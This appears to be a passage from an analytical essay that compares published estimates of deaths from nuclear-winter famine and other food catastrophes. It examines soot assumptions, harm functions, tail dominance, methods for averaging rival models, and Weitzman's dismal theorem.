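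Starving people may also eat the seed they need for the next planting, or fish a stock until it cannot recover. Either would turn a temporary shortage into a lasting one. Models that calculate each year's harvest from that year's weather alone leave out this damage.

If farming failed completely, whether nearly everyone died would depend on industrial food. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could replace all its crops and livestock before stored food ran out. One of the most scalable options is to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, which companies already do, mostly for animal feed. With some warning, feeding the country this way seems feasible, although producers would also have to scale up other foods or supplements because the bacteria don't provide complete nutrition. The analysis assumes today's factories, infrastructure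 and supply chains. A country hit by a nuclear attack would not have these, so the finding is more relevant to an eruption or a crop disease than to a war on American soil.

### Other routes to a food collapse

Large eruptions and asteroid impacts can also block sunlight. Rivers and colleagues cite annual probabilities of about 0.01% for a supervolcanic eruption and 0.0001% for a large asteroid or comet impact, compared with a much less certain 1% for nuclear war. The sulphate particles that cool the Earth after an eruption usually don't rise as high as soot from burning cities, so the cooling should last less than the 10 to 15 years expected for a severe nuclear winter.

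Smaller eruptions, including Laki in Iceland in 1783 and Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, have already caused famines. After Tambora, farmers in New England sold livestock they could no longer feed, and people began eating fish they had considered unpalatable. Researchers have better climate simulations for nuclear war than for very large eruptions, so Jehn and colleagues use the nuclear results for both.

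Harvests can also fail in several major farming regions at once without any loss of sunlight. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate of an 80% chance that such failures will cut global yields by at least 10% in at least one year this century. That works out to about 2% a year, nearly 200 times the annual probability of a supervolcanic eruption.

The rarer hazard could still cause more expected deaths. Suppose a supervolcanic winter killed 2 billion people. Its expected deaths would be 200,000 a year, and simultaneous harvest failures would have to kill about 10 million people each time to match that. According to Rivers and colleagues, the world's food supply currently covers about 116% of minimum needs, so a 10% loss would leave slightly more than the minimum. Deaths would depend mainly on how far prices rose and whether poor countries could afford imports. Harvest failures much larger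 than 10% are also possible, and the 80% figure doesn't show how likely they are.

A third route is the loss of the industry that supports farming. A severe solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, high-altitude nuclear explosions or an extreme pandemic could disable electricity grids around the world and stop the production of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Farms would have some stocks in the first year. Jehn and colleagues found that once these ran out, the median country would lose about as much of its wheat yield as it would from 37 Tg of soot. In Xia's model, that much soot cuts the world's food supply by 28% to 42%, depending on how people use feed grain.

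The effect on trade is milder, however. Most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their imports after a loss of infrastructure, compared with 50% to 100% after 37 Tg of soot, because the damage to harvests would be more evenly spread and the big exporters would keep more of their surplus. Two shocks with similar crop losses can therefore have quite different death tolls. (A world without electricity would have many other problems, which the trade model does not include.)

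### Averaging before or after the harm function

The correct way to estimate expected deaths is to work out the deaths for each possible level of soot and then average the deaths. Averaging the soot first and looking up the deaths for that single value gives the same answer only if the harm function is a straight line over all the levels of soot that could occur.

Suppose a war has a 90% chance of injecting 5 Tg of soot and a 10% chance of injecting 100 Tg. Suppose also that injections below 10 Tg kill nobody, and that deaths then rise in a straight line to 5 billion at 100 Tg. The expected death toll is 10% of 5 billion, or 500 million. The average injection is 14.5 Tg, which is 4.5 Tg above the threshold. At about 56 million deaths per teragram, an injection of that size would kill 250 million people, half the expected toll.

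Now suppose deaths reach 5 billion at 50 Tg and stay there. The true expected toll is still 500 million, because 100 Tg still kills 5 billion people. But deaths now rise more steeply before levelling off, by 125 million per teragram, so calculating deaths from the average amount of soot gives about 560 million. This overstates the expected toll by an eighth, whereas the same method halved it under the previous curve.

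| Deaths reach 5 billion at | Average the soot first | Average the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Tg | 250 million | 500 million |
| 50 Tg | 563 million | 500 million |

This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The shortcut gives too low an answer where the curve bends upwards, around the threshold, and too high an answer where it bends downwards, near the ceiling. Because the curve does both, the direction of the error depends on which levels of soot are likely.

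Luisa Rodriguez made a version of this error in a 2019 analysis of war between the United States and Russia for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. She estimated that American attacks on Russian cities would produce about 49 Tg of smoke and Russian attacks on American cities about 20 Tg. She then multiplied each figure by the probability that those attacks would happen, and added about 9 Tg of smoke from military targets. The result was about 30 Tg, with a 90% interval from 14 to 68 Tg. She applied an S-shaped harm function only after these steps.

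A real war would either include attacks on cities or not. She estimates that it would produce about 9 Tg without them and nearly 80 Tg if both sides attacked cities. Her model averages only over whether those attacks occur, since it does sample different numbers of weapons for them.

In her case the shortcut probably made the estimate too high. Her harm function rises early: about 36% of the world's people die at the bottom of her smoke range and 96% at the top. Suppose that 70% of wars produced 9 Tg of smoke and the other 30% produced 78 Tg, which would still average about 30 Tg. At most 36% of people would die in the smaller wars, so even if everyone died in the larger ones, the average death toll would be no more than about 55%, compared with her average of just over 70%.

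Grilo also averaged first, multiplying the expected number of detonations in a large war by the expected share on cities and by his best guess for the soot from each. This gave 22.1 Tg of soot, and he read the death rate for that amount from Xia's results. He defended averaging first by arguing that the relevant part of the curve is almost a straight line, since a line through zero explains 96.8% of the variation in Xia's figures for people without food. He dealt with the threshold separately, by assuming that wars with fewer than about 1,070 detonations would cause no famine deaths through the climate.

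The defence is sound for Xia's figures without trade, which rise by 51 to 58 million people per teragram up to 47 Tg. It is weaker for the response Grilo assumed, with trade, no waste and all feed grain going to people, because the share of people without enough food then rises from 0.7% at 16 Tg to 9.8% at 27 Tg. His large wars would mostly inject between about 12 and 43 Tg, so the curve bends upwards within the range where he treats it as straight, and his shortcut probably understates deaths somewhat.

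The straight line fails completely across the disputed range of soot estimates. Grilo's average large war would inject 2.7 Tg of soot using the Los Alamos figure for soot per kiloton, and 183 Tg using Toon's. The first is well below Grilo's threshold, and the second is beyond the largest injection that Xia's team modelled, by which point the curve has already begun to flatten. An analyst who thinks either team could be right needs to calculate the deaths under each figure and average them, since no single amount of soot represents both possibilities.

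## Why estimates of nuclear famine deaths differ so widely

Luisa Rodriguez, Vasco Grilo and Stan Pinsent have each modelled every step of nuclear famine, from the chance of war to the number of deaths. (Pinsent's model is part of his work on how the world could prepare for sudden cooling.) Their results correspond to about 24 million, 500,000 and 75,000 expected deaths a year respectively, so the highest is more than 300 times the lowest. The ranges in brackets below are 90% intervals.

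| | Rodriguez | Grilo | Pinsent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Nuclear exchange between the US and Russia | War with at least 1,070 detonations | War with at least 100 detonations that involves the US or Russia |
| Probability of the event | 0.38% a year | 3.3% before 2050 | 10% a century |
| Soot | 30 Tg (14 to 68) | 22.1 Tg | 0.0044 to 5 Tg per 100 small weapons on cities |
| Harm function | S-shaped, through a few earlier estimates | Based on Xia's results, no deaths below 11.3 Tg | Deaths rise faster than cooling |
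| Response | Cheap measures cover small shocks only | Food trade continues, no waste, all feed grain goes to people | Trade and adaptation usually prevent famine in mild shocks |
| Famine deaths, given the event | 5.5 billion (2.7 to 7.5 billion) | 392 million (2 million to 1.45 billion) | About 75 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 24 million | 500,000 | 75,000 |

Rodriguez published a death toll and a probability of war separately. Grilo combined them after rerunning her model with the larger population he expected by 2037, which raised her average toll to 6.7 billion. Multiplying that toll by a 9.4% chance of a nuclear exchange before 2050 gives 630 million expected deaths, compared with 12.9 million in Grilo's own estimate. Pinsent gave only expected deaths per year, and dividing that figure by his probability of war gives 75 million deaths per war.

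Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, started from the food supply instead. They put the risk of a 10% global shortfall at about 1% a year and its expected toll at about 500 million deaths, or 5 million expected deaths a year. Their causes include eruptions, extreme weather and regional nuclear war, so the total is not comparable with the other three estimates. But their harm function is much steeper at the low end than Grilo's. A 10% shortfall is only a little worse than the crop losses Xia's team found after 5 Tg of soot, and Grilo assumes 5 Tg would cause no famine deaths.

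### From 13 million deaths to 630 million

Rodriguez's total is 49 times Grilo's. Replacing his inputs with hers one after another, in the order below, accounts for the whole gap.

| Input | Grilo | Rodriguez | Effect on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the war before 2050 | 3.3% | 9.4% | × 2.9 |
| Average soot | 22.1 Tg | 30 Tg | × 2.4 |
| Share of people who die after 30 Tg | 10.5% | 76% | × 7.2 |

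Increasing the soot by a third more than doubles the deaths because Grilo's harm function rises steeply just above its threshold. The 10.5% comes from extending his line slightly beyond the range he used it for. Changing the soot and the harm function in a different order would give them different factors, but the product would be the same.

The harm function accounts for the largest part of the difference between estimates, and less than half of that part comes from different assumptions about how people would respond. Xia's main results, which assume that all food trade stops, imply that about 24% of people would go without food after 30 Tg of soot. That is 2.3 times the share in Grilo's calculation, where trade continues. Rodriguez's share is three times Xia's. She wrote before Xia's team published, and fitted her curve to the few death toll estimates then available. One of these reached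 2 billion mainly by counting people who were already short of food or could become so. She described this step and everything after it in her model as extremely speculative.

Rodriguez's probability covers any exchange between the two countries, including one that ends after a single detonation, but her smoke estimate assumes that they would fire about 2,400 weapons at military targets before any attack on cities. Grilo gives a higher probability, 32% before 2050, for a nuclear attack anywhere in the world, but in his estimate only 10.3% of those attacks grow into a large war. If the same fraction of Rodriguez's exchanges grew to the size she modelled and the others caused no famine, her estimate would fall from 630 million to about 65 million. That fraction is probably too low for a war between the countries with the two largest arsenals, since the forecasts behind it cover attacks by anyone.

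Grilo's main objection is to Rodriguez's interval. When he reran her model, a nuclear exchange killed between 41% and 99.6% of people, a range he considers too narrow and too high. It is certainly too narrow. Rodriguez drew optimistic and pessimistic harm functions, but the published interval uses only her best guess. She also assumed, for the estimate, that the research on nuclear winter is right, and wrote that expected harm could shrink substantially without that assumption.

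The upper end of her smoke range was also sensitive to modelling choices. In December 2019 she corrected three typing errors in her formulas, stopped averaging over the sizes of attacks on cities, and added repeat strikes on big cities and military targets near populated areas. These changes raised her average smoke estimate from 20 to 30 Tg. They also raised the chance of more than 50 Tg, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter, from just under 1% to 11%. That chance would be 77% if both countries aimed only at cities.

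Grilo's distribution looks too narrow at the high end. It implies about a 1 in 14,000 chance that a nuclear attack would starve at least 41% of humanity, although he adds that uncertainty about the model makes the real chance higher. By his scaling, the average large war would kill about 37% of people if Toon's figure for soot per kiloton were right. Even a 10% chance that Toon's figure is right would therefore put the probability of such losses far above 1 in 14,000.

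### Why Grilo and Pinsent differ

Grilo and Pinsent both doubt the most severe predictions of nuclear winter, yet Grilo's annual estimate is 6.6 times Pinsent's. Most of the gap comes from their different estimates of the chance of war. Grilo's forecasts imply a 12.5% chance of a war with at least 100 detonations before 2050, or nearly 0.5% a year. Pinsent uses a lower figure, 0.1% a year, partly because he counts only wars that involve the United States or Russia.

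Grilo and Pinsent estimate similar expected famine deaths given at least 100 detonations, at about 103 million and 75 million. Both took their soot figures from Los Alamos and Toon's group and their crop losses from Xia's team, so an error in any of these sources would affect both estimates. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

*Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) cites a risk of full-scale nuclear war of about 0.3% a year. Over the 26 years Grilo considers, the risk is 7.5%, which is between his figure and Rodriguez's. The published probabilities of a very large war therefore differ by a factor of about three, far less than the estimates of soot or of deaths per teragram of soot.

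### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from Grilo's 392 million deaths in a large war and changes a single assumption in each row.

| Change | Deaths in a large war | Multiple of 392 million |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos's soot per kiloton | 47 million | 0.12 |
| Half of food trade stops, half of that because of the climate | 500 million | 1.3 |
| All food trade stops because of the climate | 830 million | 2.1 |
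| No food trade and no adaptation | 2.2 billion | 5.6 |
| Rodriguez's harm function | More than 3.2 billion | More than 8 |
| Toon's soot per kiloton | 3.2 billion | 8.3 |

The first and last rows use Grilo's assumption that deaths are proportional to soot. In the last row, about 37% of people die. Rivers and colleagues provide a rough check. In their model of 150 Tg of soot with trade but without resilient foods, between 31% and 48% of people would go short of food. The first row is inconsistent with Grilo's own threshold, under which 2.7 Tg of soot would kill nobody.

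The assumed soot per kiloton also affects how many detonations it takes to cause famine, and therefore how likely famine is. The table shows only its effect on severity. Grilo set his cut-off at 1,070 detonations, the point where soot would reach 11.3 Tg. With Toon's figure, about 130 detonations would be enough, and Grilo's forecasts give a 36% chance that an attack leads to that many. With the Los Alamos figure, it would take about 8,800 of the 9,400 warheads Grilo expects to exist.

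The same two inputs are the most uncertain in Grilo's calculation. He assigned each factor a ratio between its 95th and 5th percentiles: 3.7 for the number of detonations in a large war, 4.4 for yield, 68 for soot per kiloton, and 100 for the death rate at a given amount of soot. If the factors are independent and lognormal, the death rate accounts for 49% of the variance and soot per kiloton for 42%. Grilo calls the ratio of 100 an "out of thin air guess".

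Denkenberger thinks Grilo is too optimistic about the response. He argues that, without much preparation, a war of this size could starve about 25% of people, the same share as in the row with no trade and no adaptation. He expects the cold to disrupt trade in food and farm supplies even in countries that aren't bombed, and he thinks further wars or a breakdown of law could follow.

Grilo replies that his estimate covers only deaths caused by the change in climate, and that he attributes most of the lost trade to the destruction of infrastructure. He also lists reasons why his figure could be too high, including food aid, rationing of stocks and crops that tolerate cold. He assumes, without much confidence, that the two sets of errors roughly cancel. Separating deaths by cause is reasonable for comparing hazards, but it means that the figure of 392 million does not cover all famine deaths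 after a nuclear war.

Trade and adaptation affect the worst outcomes far more than the average. Without either, the average death rate is 5.6 times higher, while the probability that nuclear winter starves at least half of humanity before 2050 rises almost 1,900-fold, from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 160.

These choices also determine whether famine would kill more people than the explosions. Grilo puts direct deaths in a large war at about 337 million, slightly fewer than his estimate for famine. Famine would kill 14% as many people as the explosions if the Los Alamos soot figure is used, and almost ten times as many if Toon's is used. In *Nuclear Winter*, Bean (2022) goes further than Los Alamos and argues that Toon's 2008 study overestimated soot by a factor of around 191, which would reduce its 180 Tg to less than 1 Tg. That factor is the product of six corrections, the largest of which is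 8.5.

Pinsent makes a similar point about the other side. If each of a model's four factors is 50% too favourable to cooling, the soot estimate is about five times too high. He admits that he may have made the same error in the opposite direction.

### Blending the two fire models

Grilo and Pinsent both represented the disagreement between Los Alamos and Toon's group as a single range of soot values. Pinsent modelled the soot from 100 small weapons as a lognormal distribution with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.0044 Tg and 5 Tg, and set values outside that range to the nearer endpoint. The resulting mean is about 0.7 Tg.

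Michael Hinge, who co-wrote the study of resilient foods by Rivers and colleagues, considers this unsound. He thinks the main question is whether firestorms form, because soot rises high if they do and mostly stays low otherwise. He would estimate how many detonations would start firestorms and weight the soot accordingly. A smooth curve puts most of its probability on values between the two teams' results, which neither team's model supports. Pinsent's average matches that of a 14% chance of 5 Tg and an 86% chance of almost no soot, although nobody argued for a 14% chance.

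Hinge also gives Los Alamos less weight because, he says, its model cannot reproduce the smoke column at Hiroshima, which photographs show reaching the stratosphere. In his 2023 review, he argued that 750 detonations could cool the world by 3°C, even with less fuel than Toon's group assumes, if enough of them started firestorms.

Grilo responds by citing the high-fuel Los Alamos simulations, in which a firestorm lifted a barely larger share of its soot above 12 km. The disagreement is therefore about more than whether firestorms form. But those simulations left out the heat released by condensing water vapour, and this omission supports Hinge's view that Los Alamos may be wrong about firestorms in particular. Pinsent accepts that the question is close to a yes-or-no one, and says he used a smooth curve because he could not find a fair way to weight the two answers.

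Pinsent got the low end of his range by reducing the Los Alamos result from 0.2 Tg to 0.0044 Tg, on the grounds that only a fraction of the soot would reach the stratosphere. But the 0.2 Tg already included only soot above 12 km. A cut of about that size is still defensible as a correction for the model's exaggerated soot production, and Grilo made nearly the same cut for that reason. Unlike Grilo, though, Pinsent did not add the soot that sunlight would lift later or adjust for denser cities.

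He also tested a low end of 0.5 Tg, which raises the median soot injection about tenfold and the average less than threefold. He found that this changed the cooling far more than restricting the model to wars with at least 1,000 detonations did.

### Where the expected deaths lie

Rodriguez's estimate cannot be tail-dominated. In Grilo's rerun, a nuclear exchange kills 76% of people on average, so even if everyone died in the worst tenth of exchanges, those exchanges would account for only 13% of expected deaths. Most of the inequality in her model comes from whether an exchange happens, so the model shows annual dominance.

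Doubt about nuclear winter could change the conclusion only if it were strong. Assuming no famine follows if her model is wrong, the worst tenth of exchanges would account for more than half of expected deaths only if the model had less than about a one in four chance of being right.

For a large war, Grilo's published distribution also narrowly fails the test. He described the death rate with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0% and 100%. The worst tenth of outcomes, with death rates above 11.9%, account for about 41% of expected deaths. But he calculated the curve's width, a ratio of 702 between the 95th and 5th percentiles, by multiplying lognormal factors. A lognormal with the same average and ratio has a spread of 2, and its worst tenth accounts for about 70% of expected deaths even with the population cap. The evidence doesn't favour either curve.

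In Pinsent's model, the annual burden of deaths peaks at catastrophes of around 6°C of cooling. This is far into the tail, because only 1% of large wars in the model cool the land by at least 4°C. (His 90% interval of 0.004°C to 4°C would make it 5%.) Pinsent calls the 6°C catastrophes "moderate", which makes his finding appear to contradict tail dominance, but they are moderate only in comparison with predictions of 10°C or more.

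About 80% of the wars in his model cause less than 1°C of cooling. If those wars cause few famine deaths, nearly all of the expected deaths come from the other 20%. Because deaths rise with cooling, the colder half of that group, the worst tenth of all the wars, must account for at least half of those deaths. It should account for well over half, because deaths rise faster than in proportion to cooling.

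In their second paper, Denkenberger and Pearce give a full-scale war about a 20% chance of causing mass starvation in the United States. They put American deaths from a war between the US and Russia at about 100 million. If starvation killed the same number of Americans whenever it happened, the worst tenth of wars would account for about half of the expected starvation deaths. Any variation in the toll would raise that share.

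| Estimate | Event | Share from the worst 10% | Tail-dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | US–Russia exchange | At most 13% | No |
| Grilo, beta distribution | At least 1,070 detonations | 41% | No |
| Grilo, lognormal instead | At least 1,070 detonations | About 70% | Yes |
| Grilo | Any nuclear attack | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| Pinsent | At least 100 detonations, US or Russia | Well over half | Yes, if mild cooling kills few |
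| Denkenberger and Pearce, US only | Full-scale war | At least half | On the threshold |

With Grilo's beta distribution, the tail accounts for most expected famine deaths if the event is any nuclear attack, but not if it is a large war. He estimates that only about a tenth of attacks escalate into large wars and assumes that the rest cause no famine through climate effects. The worst tenth of attacks therefore account for nearly all expected famine deaths, whichever distribution describes the large wars. The same would be true of Rodriguez's harm function if she applied it to every nuclear attack, with Grilo's chance of escalation and no famine after smaller wars.

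## Estimating an average when the tail cannot be observed

Researchers can average the death tolls of past wars and epidemics, but for nuclear famine they can only average model estimates. Both methods are less reliable when the tail dominates, because historical records usually lack the outcomes that account for most of the mean, and models can give enormously different estimates of those outcomes.

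### Why the average of past events is usually too low

In the imaginary hazard from the first section, 1% of events kill a billion people, and those events account for 10 million of the average 11 million deaths per event. Suppose historians had a complete and accurate record of 20, 50 or 100 events from this hazard. The average toll in the record would depend almost entirely on how many billion-death events it happened to contain.

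| Events in the record | Chance of no billion-death event | Average toll in that case | Chance of exactly one | Average toll in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | About 1 million | 17% | About 51 million |
| 50 | 61% | About 1 million | 31% | About 21 million |
| 100 | 37% | About 1 million | 37% | About 11 million |

A record of 50 events will most likely give an average of about 1 million deaths, less than a tenth of the true mean. If it contains one billion-death event, the average will be nearly twice the true mean. These errors cancel out across all possible records, so statisticians call the sample mean unbiased. But historians have only one such record, and its average is probably far too low.

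The standard error shrinks slowly as events are added. Reducing it to 10% of the mean would take about 8,100 events, or more than 800,000 years at one event a century.

Smooth distributions have the same problem. For a lognormal, 69% of outcomes are below the mean if σ = 1 and 84% if σ = 2. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates these percentages for the mirror-image case of negative outcomes. For a power law with a tail exponent of 1.15, just over 90% of outcomes are below the mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that a sample average of very heavy-tailed data becomes informative only with orders of magnitude more data than researchers usually have.

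The shadow mean that Cirillo and Taleb calculated from a fitted curve can correct for the missing events. For wars, using tolls that were not rescaled, it was 1.6 to 7.5 times the average in the record, depending on the minimum toll. These multiples don't measure how much the record leaves out, because the analyst has to choose how the curve behaves beyond the record. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) explains that a tail with a limit and a tail without one look almost the same in the data when the largest observed event is far below the maximum possible one. The method therefore replaces sampling error with model uncertainty.

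### Pooling two rival soot estimates

Grilo used two estimates of the soot produced by each kiloton detonated on cities. The Los Alamos work gives 3.15×10⁻⁵ Tg, and Toon's group gives 2.15×10⁻³ Tg. He combined them with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. Other methods give much higher averages.

| Treatment of the two figures | Average soot per kiloton | Multiple of the geometric mean |
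|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 2.6×10⁻⁴ Tg | 1 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal | 5.9×10⁻⁴ Tg | 2.28 |
| Equal chance that either is right | 1.1×10⁻³ Tg | 4.2 |
| Random sample of two from a lognormal | 2.4×10⁻³ Tg | 9.3 |
| 25th and 75th percentiles of a lognormal | 3.5×10⁻² Tg | 134 |

Grilo chose the geometric mean partly because a distribution that looks reasonable can easily have an absurd right tail that inflates its mean. In the last row, for example, the average is 16 times higher than Toon's figure. He also had no good sense of which percentiles the two results represent, so he preferred to treat them as random draws from a lognormal distribution. The geometric mean of such draws is the maximum likelihood estimate of the distribution's median (the median that makes the two results most probable).

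But expected deaths depend on the mean, not the median. Grilo later acknowledged that he had confused the two, and guessed that correcting this would roughly double his estimate of famine deaths, in line with the factor of 2.28 from the percentile reading he had rejected. If the two figures are random draws, the maximum likelihood estimate of the mean is 9.3 times the geometric mean and higher than either team's figure. The mean depends heavily on the distribution's spread, which is hard to estimate from two data points.

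The argument for an arithmetic average is that expected deaths, by definition, weight each model's toll by the chance that the model is right. If the two models are equally likely to be right, the average soot is 4.2 times the geometric mean, and Toon's figure accounts for about 99% of that average. Grilo's tolls for a large war are 47 million deaths with the Los Alamos figure and 3.2 billion with Toon's. Their average is about 1.6 billion, compared with his estimate of 392 million.

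Using the geometric mean is equivalent to giving Toon's figure an 11% chance of being right and the Los Alamos figure 89%. These weights depend only on the ratio between the two figures. If Toon's figure were 100 times higher, its implied chance would fall to about 1%, whatever the quality of the evidence for it. If one team predicted no soot at all, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of what the other team predicted.

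Grilo's worry about extreme values is still reasonable, because the highest estimate can dominate an arithmetic average. A careless analyst could raise the average a hundredfold by publishing an absurdly high figure. Analysts can limit this problem by giving a poorly supported model a low probability and explaining why. An analyst who thinks Toon's figure has a 10% chance of being right gets about 370 million deaths, close to Grilo's result, and readers who disagree can change the 10%.

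### Rival models or repeated measurements

Whether to average over models also depends on what the separate results represent. The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed about this for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) averaged the levels of warming that 22 studies each gave a 5% chance of exceeding, and the result was 7°C.

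Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that averaging percentiles across studies discards information if the studies are at all independent. In his example, one group has 10 observations and another has 10,000. The 95th percentile for the estimated mean is 0.70 in the small group and 0.020 in the large one. Averaging these percentiles gives 0.36, but pooling all the observations gives 0.020, because the small group adds almost no information.

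Weitzman answered an earlier version of this objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that most climate scientists would see the 22 studies as different models with different methods, not as repeated observations from one correct model. More such studies do not narrow the range the way more observations do.

The soot estimates fit Weitzman's description better, since Los Alamos and Toon's group disagree about how fires behave. But Nordhaus is right that averaging percentiles is a poor method, even for rival models. An analyst should instead average the models' probabilities of exceeding each level. One of the 22 studies had no finite 95th percentile, which would have made Weitzman's average infinite, so he substituted 8.2°C from another table. Averaging probabilities would have avoided this problem, because they are never larger than 1.

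Combining expert forecasts involves the same choice between arithmetic and geometric means. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of them understands the hazard and nobody knows which. If both are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, and they tend to be wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed amount, a figure nearer 1% is easier to defend.

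### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the extreme case, an unobserved tail can make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that this can happen when someone has to learn the spread of a distribution from limited data.

Marginal utility is the value of an extra unit of consumption. In a common model, it equals C^(−η), where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, if a society's consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit would be worth 100 times as much as it is today.

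Next, suppose that the logarithm of future consumption, Y, is normal with a known mean μ and a known spread s. Then

expected marginal utility = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This is finite for any value of s, because the probability of very low consumption falls faster than its cost rises.

In the third step, the analyst does not know s and must infer it from n observations and a prior, which assigns probabilities to the values of s before seeing the data. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), which treats all scales alike. Averaging the normal curves over the possible values of s, weighted by their probabilities after seeing the data, gives a Student-t distribution, whose tail is a power law. With ten degrees of freedom, or roughly ten observations, the chance of an outcome more than five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a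 normal curve with a known spread.

As Y falls, marginal utility rises exponentially, while the probability of such low values falls only as a power of Y. Their product eventually grows without limit, so expected marginal utility is infinite. More data delay this growth but don't prevent it. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure a little extra future consumption.

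Weitzman did not take the infinite answer literally. He made it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption based on the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. If that value is V times a person's consumption and η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption. This is about 1% when V is 100, and about 0.1% when V is 1,000, which he considered more suitable for a whole civilisation.

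The expected loss then depends on V. Lowering minimum consumption from 1% to 0.1% raises the highest possible marginal utility 100-fold. If the tail of log consumption has an exponent of 10, the chance of consumption falling to the minimum becomes only about 58 times smaller. With a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it would become more than 800,000 times smaller. In practice, the theorem means that the expected loss depends on a number nobody can estimate well, and Weitzman stressed that this remains true after the infinity is removed.

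### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

Nordhaus argued that the theorem relies on very strong assumptions, including that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is too expensive.

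He also showed that, if the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c is proportional to c^a for small c, a fat tail makes expected marginal utility infinite only if η is at least a. To estimate a, he examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 15% over a decade gave an exponent of 4.2, and falls of more than 70% gave 2.4. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough, since an exponent of 3 would require a risk aversion of at least 4.

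That threshold is too high by one. Nordhaus wrote his condition for the exponent of the probability density, but his estimates come from cumulative curves. With an exponent of 3, an infinite result therefore requires a risk aversion of 3, and for the largest falls it requires about 2.4. Economists commonly use values between 1.5 and 4, so his data don't clearly rule one out. The data are also weak evidence about a global collapse, because the countries could trade with a functioning world and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

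Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the distribution might have a fat tail but limited marginal utility. He compared a fat-tailed power law for warming with a thin-tailed exponential curve. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 4.1% under the power law and 0.67% under the exponential. In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. The table applies his formulas with η = 2 and different limits on marginal utility, which is 1 without warming.

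| Consumption below which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of normal | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

In the first row, the case for reducing emissions is stronger with the thin tail. Pindyck's exponential curve makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of more than 2°C compared with 23% for the power law, and the limit prevents the extreme outcomes from offsetting this difference. He concluded that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin is not enough to decide policy.

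The thin tail gives a higher value than the fat one only if marginal utility stops rising by the time consumption has fallen about 90%. If the limit is Weitzman's minimum, 1% of original consumption, the fat tail gives nearly five times the value of the thin one, and at 0.1% it gives 23 times. Pindyck is right that a limit removes the infinity, but his model also supports Weitzman's point that the answer depends on where the limit is.

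The population cap already limits expected deaths. A part of the tail with probability q can contribute at most 8 billion × q deaths, so leaving out outcomes with a combined chance of 1 in 10,000 lowers the mean by at most 800,000. Expected monetary loss from deaths is limited in the same way if society places a fixed value on preventing each death. The infinite expectation in the dismal theorem therefore cannot arise for expected deaths, but the omitted 800,000 could still be several times the contribution of all other outcomes.

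Nordhaus uses "strong tail dominance" for cases where the answer keeps changing without limit as an analyst includes ever rarer outcomes, and "weak tail dominance" for cases where the tail matters a great deal but the answer eventually settles. Expected deaths can show only weak tail dominance.

### Cutting off the tail and inventing one

Analysts often remove the tail by assumption because its probabilities seem too speculative. According to Weitzman, one compilation by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change changed the published distributions to give zero probability to a climate sensitivity above 10°C. Choosing a thin-tailed curve has nearly the same effect. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a power law and a normal curve that both give a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance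 of exceeding 10°C is 1.4% with the power law but about 1 in 1.4 million with the normal curve.

If a harm function assigns little harm to extreme outcomes, even a fat tail can have little effect on the estimated average. In DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%, whereas Pindyck's formula reduces consumption by 91%. Weitzman calculated that if 10°C of warming arrived after two centuries of 2% annual growth, the DICE loss would be equivalent to lowering the growth rate over that period to 1.9%. He added that Nordhaus never meant the formula to apply to such high temperatures.

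The opposite error is to choose a distribution arbitrarily and so include a tail that no evidence supports. If the two teams' soot figures are treated as the 25th and 75th percentiles of a lognormal, 99% of the expected soot comes from fires that produce more than Toon's figure, the higher of the two. With Grilo's fuel load, the average would require about a fifth of the mass of all the fuel in the burned area to reach the stratosphere as soot. Even oil turns only about 5% of its mass into soot when it burns. This is a good physical reason to cut the tail, however the dispute between the teams is resolved.

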